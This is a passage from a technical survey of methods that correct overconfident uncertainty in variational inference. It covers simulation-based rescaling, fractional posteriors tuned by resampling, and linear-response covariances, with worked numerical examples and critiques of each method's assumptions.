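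There is also a theoretical reason to doubt the correction, which uses only $\tilde p$ and never compares it with the exact posterior. If the second network could output any class probabilities, the best value of the objective for each action would be the logarithm of that action's expected utility under $\tilde p$. The best action would then be the one the analyst would have chosen without the correction. Any improvement has to come from the method's approximations, such as the linearised utility, or from the way the network smooths predictions across inputs, and neither can recover variance missing from $\tilde p$.

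### Widening intervals with simulated data

Simulation-based calibration compares $q$ with known true values, so it can measure how much wider an interval should be. Cai and colleagues use this comparison to correct one scalar quantity at a time. For each simulated data set, they record the distance from the mean of $q$ to the true value, in units of $q$'s standard deviation. The standard deviation of these distances would be 1 for a calibrated method. If it is larger, they stretch $q$ around its mean by that factor. A second version searches for the stretching factor that gives the right coverage for intervals at a chosen level.

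The method was first tested on a one-parameter Gaussian model whose posterior had been artificially narrowed by a factor of three, so the correct scaling was known. The first version of the method estimated the scaling at 3.08. The second gave estimates between 2.98 and 3.17, depending on the level of the interval.

They then fitted a mean-field Gaussian to 1,000 data sets simulated from the eight-schools model and corrected the interval for the average effect across schools. The first version gave a scaling of 2.48 and the second gave 2.41 to 2.56. After correction, the 95 per cent intervals covered the true value about 95 per cent of the time. (One printed coverage, 0.987 for the 90 per cent interval, must be a misprint, because the wider 95 per cent interval with the same scaling has a coverage of 0.949.)

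These scalings widen $q$ by more than is needed to match the width of the exact posterior, which was only about twice as wide. A slip in the text reverses this comparison. The extra widening compensates for the centre of $q$, which was too high for some data sets and too low for others. The corrected intervals have the right coverage on average but are roughly a quarter wider than those from the exact posterior. In a decision such as stocking, the analyst would carry a larger safety margin than exact inference requires and would still start from the wrong centre.

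In the running example the centre is right, so the correction is exact for $z_1$. With a scaling factor of $1/0.436=2.29$, the shop orders 1,164 units and the analyst takes the precaution. Applying the same factor to $z_2$ as well produces the forward-KL fit, in which the difference has variance 2. The sum and the difference need separate factors of 3.16 and 0.73, respectively.

For the control problem, an analyst could recalibrate the quantity in the loss, $z_1+az_2$, separately for each candidate $a$. The rescaled variance would then be $1+1.8a+a^2$, and the controller would choose the best action, $a=-0.9$. This adds little computation because the same simulated fits can be reused for every $a$. Recalibrating this way becomes impractical when an action has many components or the loss depends on more than one scalar quantity.

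Each factor is also limited because it is an average over the prior. In the earlier case, $q$ is exact for 98 per cent of simulated data sets and has the running example's error for the other 2 per cent, so the scaling is $\sqrt{0.98+0.02\times5.26}=1.04$. An analyst whose real data belong to the 2 per cent would widen the interval by 4 per cent when it needs to be 129 per cent wider.

Cai and colleagues show that simulating only from parameter values that the real data support, with no other change to the method, would damage even an exact posterior. For a standard Gaussian prior and one observation $y$ with noise variance 1, this "correction" would move the posterior mean from $y/2$ to $3y/4$ and reduce the standard deviation from 0.71 to 0.61.

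### Weakening the likelihood

Liu and Li (2025), in *Bend to Mend*, widen the intervals for model parameters by changing the posterior that $q$ approximates. They raise the likelihood to a power $\omega$ between 0 and 1, which gives the fractional posterior

$$p_\omega(\theta\mid x)\propto p(\theta)\,p(x\mid\theta)^\omega.$$

This resembles warming the posterior, except that the prior keeps its full weight. In models with latent variables, they also raise the latent variables' distribution to the power $\omega$ and adjust the ELBO to match. They choose $\omega$ from the data in four steps:

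1. Split the data at random into two halves.
2. Fit $q$ to the first half and use its mean as a stand-in for the true parameter.
3. Resample the second half many times, fit $q$ to each resample, and count how often the interval contains the stand-in.
4. Repeat for a grid of values of $\omega$, keep the one whose coverage is closest to the target, and use it to fit the full data set.

The fits can run in parallel, and the analyst can store and reuse them for any other parameter. The target is frequentist coverage, which is how often the intervals would contain the true parameter over repeated data sets. This goal differs from matching the exact posterior, although the two usually agree when the model is correct and there is plenty of data.

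In simulations with 1,000 to 3,000 observations from a mixture of two Gaussians, the corrected 95 per cent intervals for the mixing proportion had coverage close to 95 per cent, while standard variational intervals had much lower coverage. The results for a mixture of regressions were similar.

Liu and Li also applied the method to 272 eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, which fall into a long and a short group. The correction differed greatly between parameters. It widened the interval for the share of eruptions in the larger group from 0.584–0.698 to 0.538–0.726, but did not change the interval for the average length of a long eruption. The interval for the average waiting time after a short eruption went from 53.5–55.9 minutes to 52.0–60.4 minutes, so its centre shifted as well as its width increasing.

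In the earlier example of estimating two means, no single power suits every quantity. For each mean separately, the right power is 0.19, the ratio of the variational variance to the exact one. For the sum of the means, it is 0.1. For the difference, it would be 1.9, which is outside the permitted range, so the interval stays too wide.

Liu and Li present a theorem that coverage approaches the target as the data and the number of resamples grow. One of its assumptions is that some unique $\omega$ in the range gives the right coverage, which fails for the difference of the two means. There is a more basic problem with the stand-in. Suppose $q$ is already the exact posterior for the mean of some Gaussian data, under a flat prior, so its 95 per cent interval has the right coverage at any sample size. The gap between the stand-in and the centre of a resampled interval combines three independent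 errors, from the first half, the second half and the resampling. Each has the same variance as $q$ does when fitted to half the data. The interval therefore contains the stand-in with an average probability of only

$$P\left(|Z|<1.96/\sqrt3\right)=0.74,$$

where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian, and the method would widen an interval that needed no correction. More data doesn't help. The proof replaces the true parameter with the stand-in because the two converge, but the interval shrinks just as fast. The simulations are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

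Liu and Li acknowledge that splitting the data also makes the results more variable in small samples, and suggest other splitting ratios or resampling schemes as future work. Computation can also be slow. One fit to 3,000 observations took about 4.5 seconds, so a grid of 100 powers with 200 resamples each would take roughly a day on one processor. The method also needs many observations that share the same parameter, so it cannot correct the interval for a latent variable that belongs to a single cell, because there is nothing to resample.

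### Linear-response covariances

Unlike these rescalings, linear response gives $q$ the correlation between $z_1$ and $z_2$. Giordano, Broderick and Jordan developed the method for variational inference, most fully in *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes* (2018). It relies on the means being accurate, as they often are in a mean-field fit, and calculates the covariance from how they respond to a small change in the posterior.

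Tilt the exact posterior slightly by multiplying its density by $e^{t^\top z}$ and rescaling. A standard identity gives

$$\left.\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[z]}{dt^\top}\right|_{t=0}=\text{Cov}_p(z),$$

where $p_t$ is the tilted posterior. The method refits $q$ to $p_t$ and differentiates the mean of $q$ instead. If the means under $q$ are accurate for small tilts, so is the resulting covariance matrix.

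In the running example, tilting by $t$ in the direction of $z_1$ changes the two mean-field updates to

$$m_1=0.9\,m_2+0.19\,t,\qquad m_2=0.9\,m_1.$$

If $m_2$ stayed at zero, $m_1$ would move by $0.19t$, which corresponds to the mean-field variance. But moving $m_1$ also moves $m_2$, which pushes $m_1$ further, until $m_1=t$ and $m_2=0.9t$. The estimated variance of $z_1$ is therefore 1 and its covariance with $z_2$ is 0.9, both correct. An analyst who uses a Gaussian with this covariance matrix has no regret in the stocking, precaution or control problem.

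The analyst doesn't have to refit anything. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the reverse KL with respect to the parameters of $q$, at the optimum, and let $J$ contain the derivatives of the means of $q$ with respect to the same parameters. The linear-response covariance is

$$\hat\Sigma=JH^{-1}J^\top.$$

The unknown $\log p(x)$ does not affect $H$, so the analyst can compute $H$ from the ELBO. The linear response formula also improves the variance estimate when the posterior isn't Gaussian. For the gene with a count of 3, the best Gaussian approximation has variance 0.30, while linear response gives 0.32, which matches the exact posterior variance to two decimal places.

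Linear response fails when a small tilt of the posterior changes the means under $q$ differently from the exact means. In the earlier example with modes at −5 and 5, $q$ covers only one mode. A small tilt moves probability from one mode to the other, which changes the exact mean a lot, but $q$ shifts only slightly within its mode. Linear response then gives a variance of about 1 instead of 26. It also corrects only the covariance matrix, so a decision that depends on a skewed or heavy tail can still be wrong. Liu and Li similarly note that correcting the variance is not enough to guarantee an interval's coverage.

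The matrix $H$ has a row for every parameter of $q$, so a mean-field Gaussian over 1,000 unknowns gives it 2,000 rows. Stephenson and Broderick note that corrections of this kind often scale worse than mean-field inference, either with the number of data points or the number of unknowns. If the decision needs only a few variances, the analyst can solve for those with less computation than inverting the whole matrix would take. In a VAE with a fixed decoder, each data point has its own small matrix. However, the formula assumes that $q$ is at its optimum, and the encoder's output may not be, so the analyst should first improve $q$ for that data point by maximising its ELBO directly.

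Linear response cannot correct a badly fitted model. With the noise variance of 3.25 that maximizing the ELBO gave earlier, linear response would recover the fitted model's exact posterior, but the controller's loss would still be 0.28 higher than with the best action.
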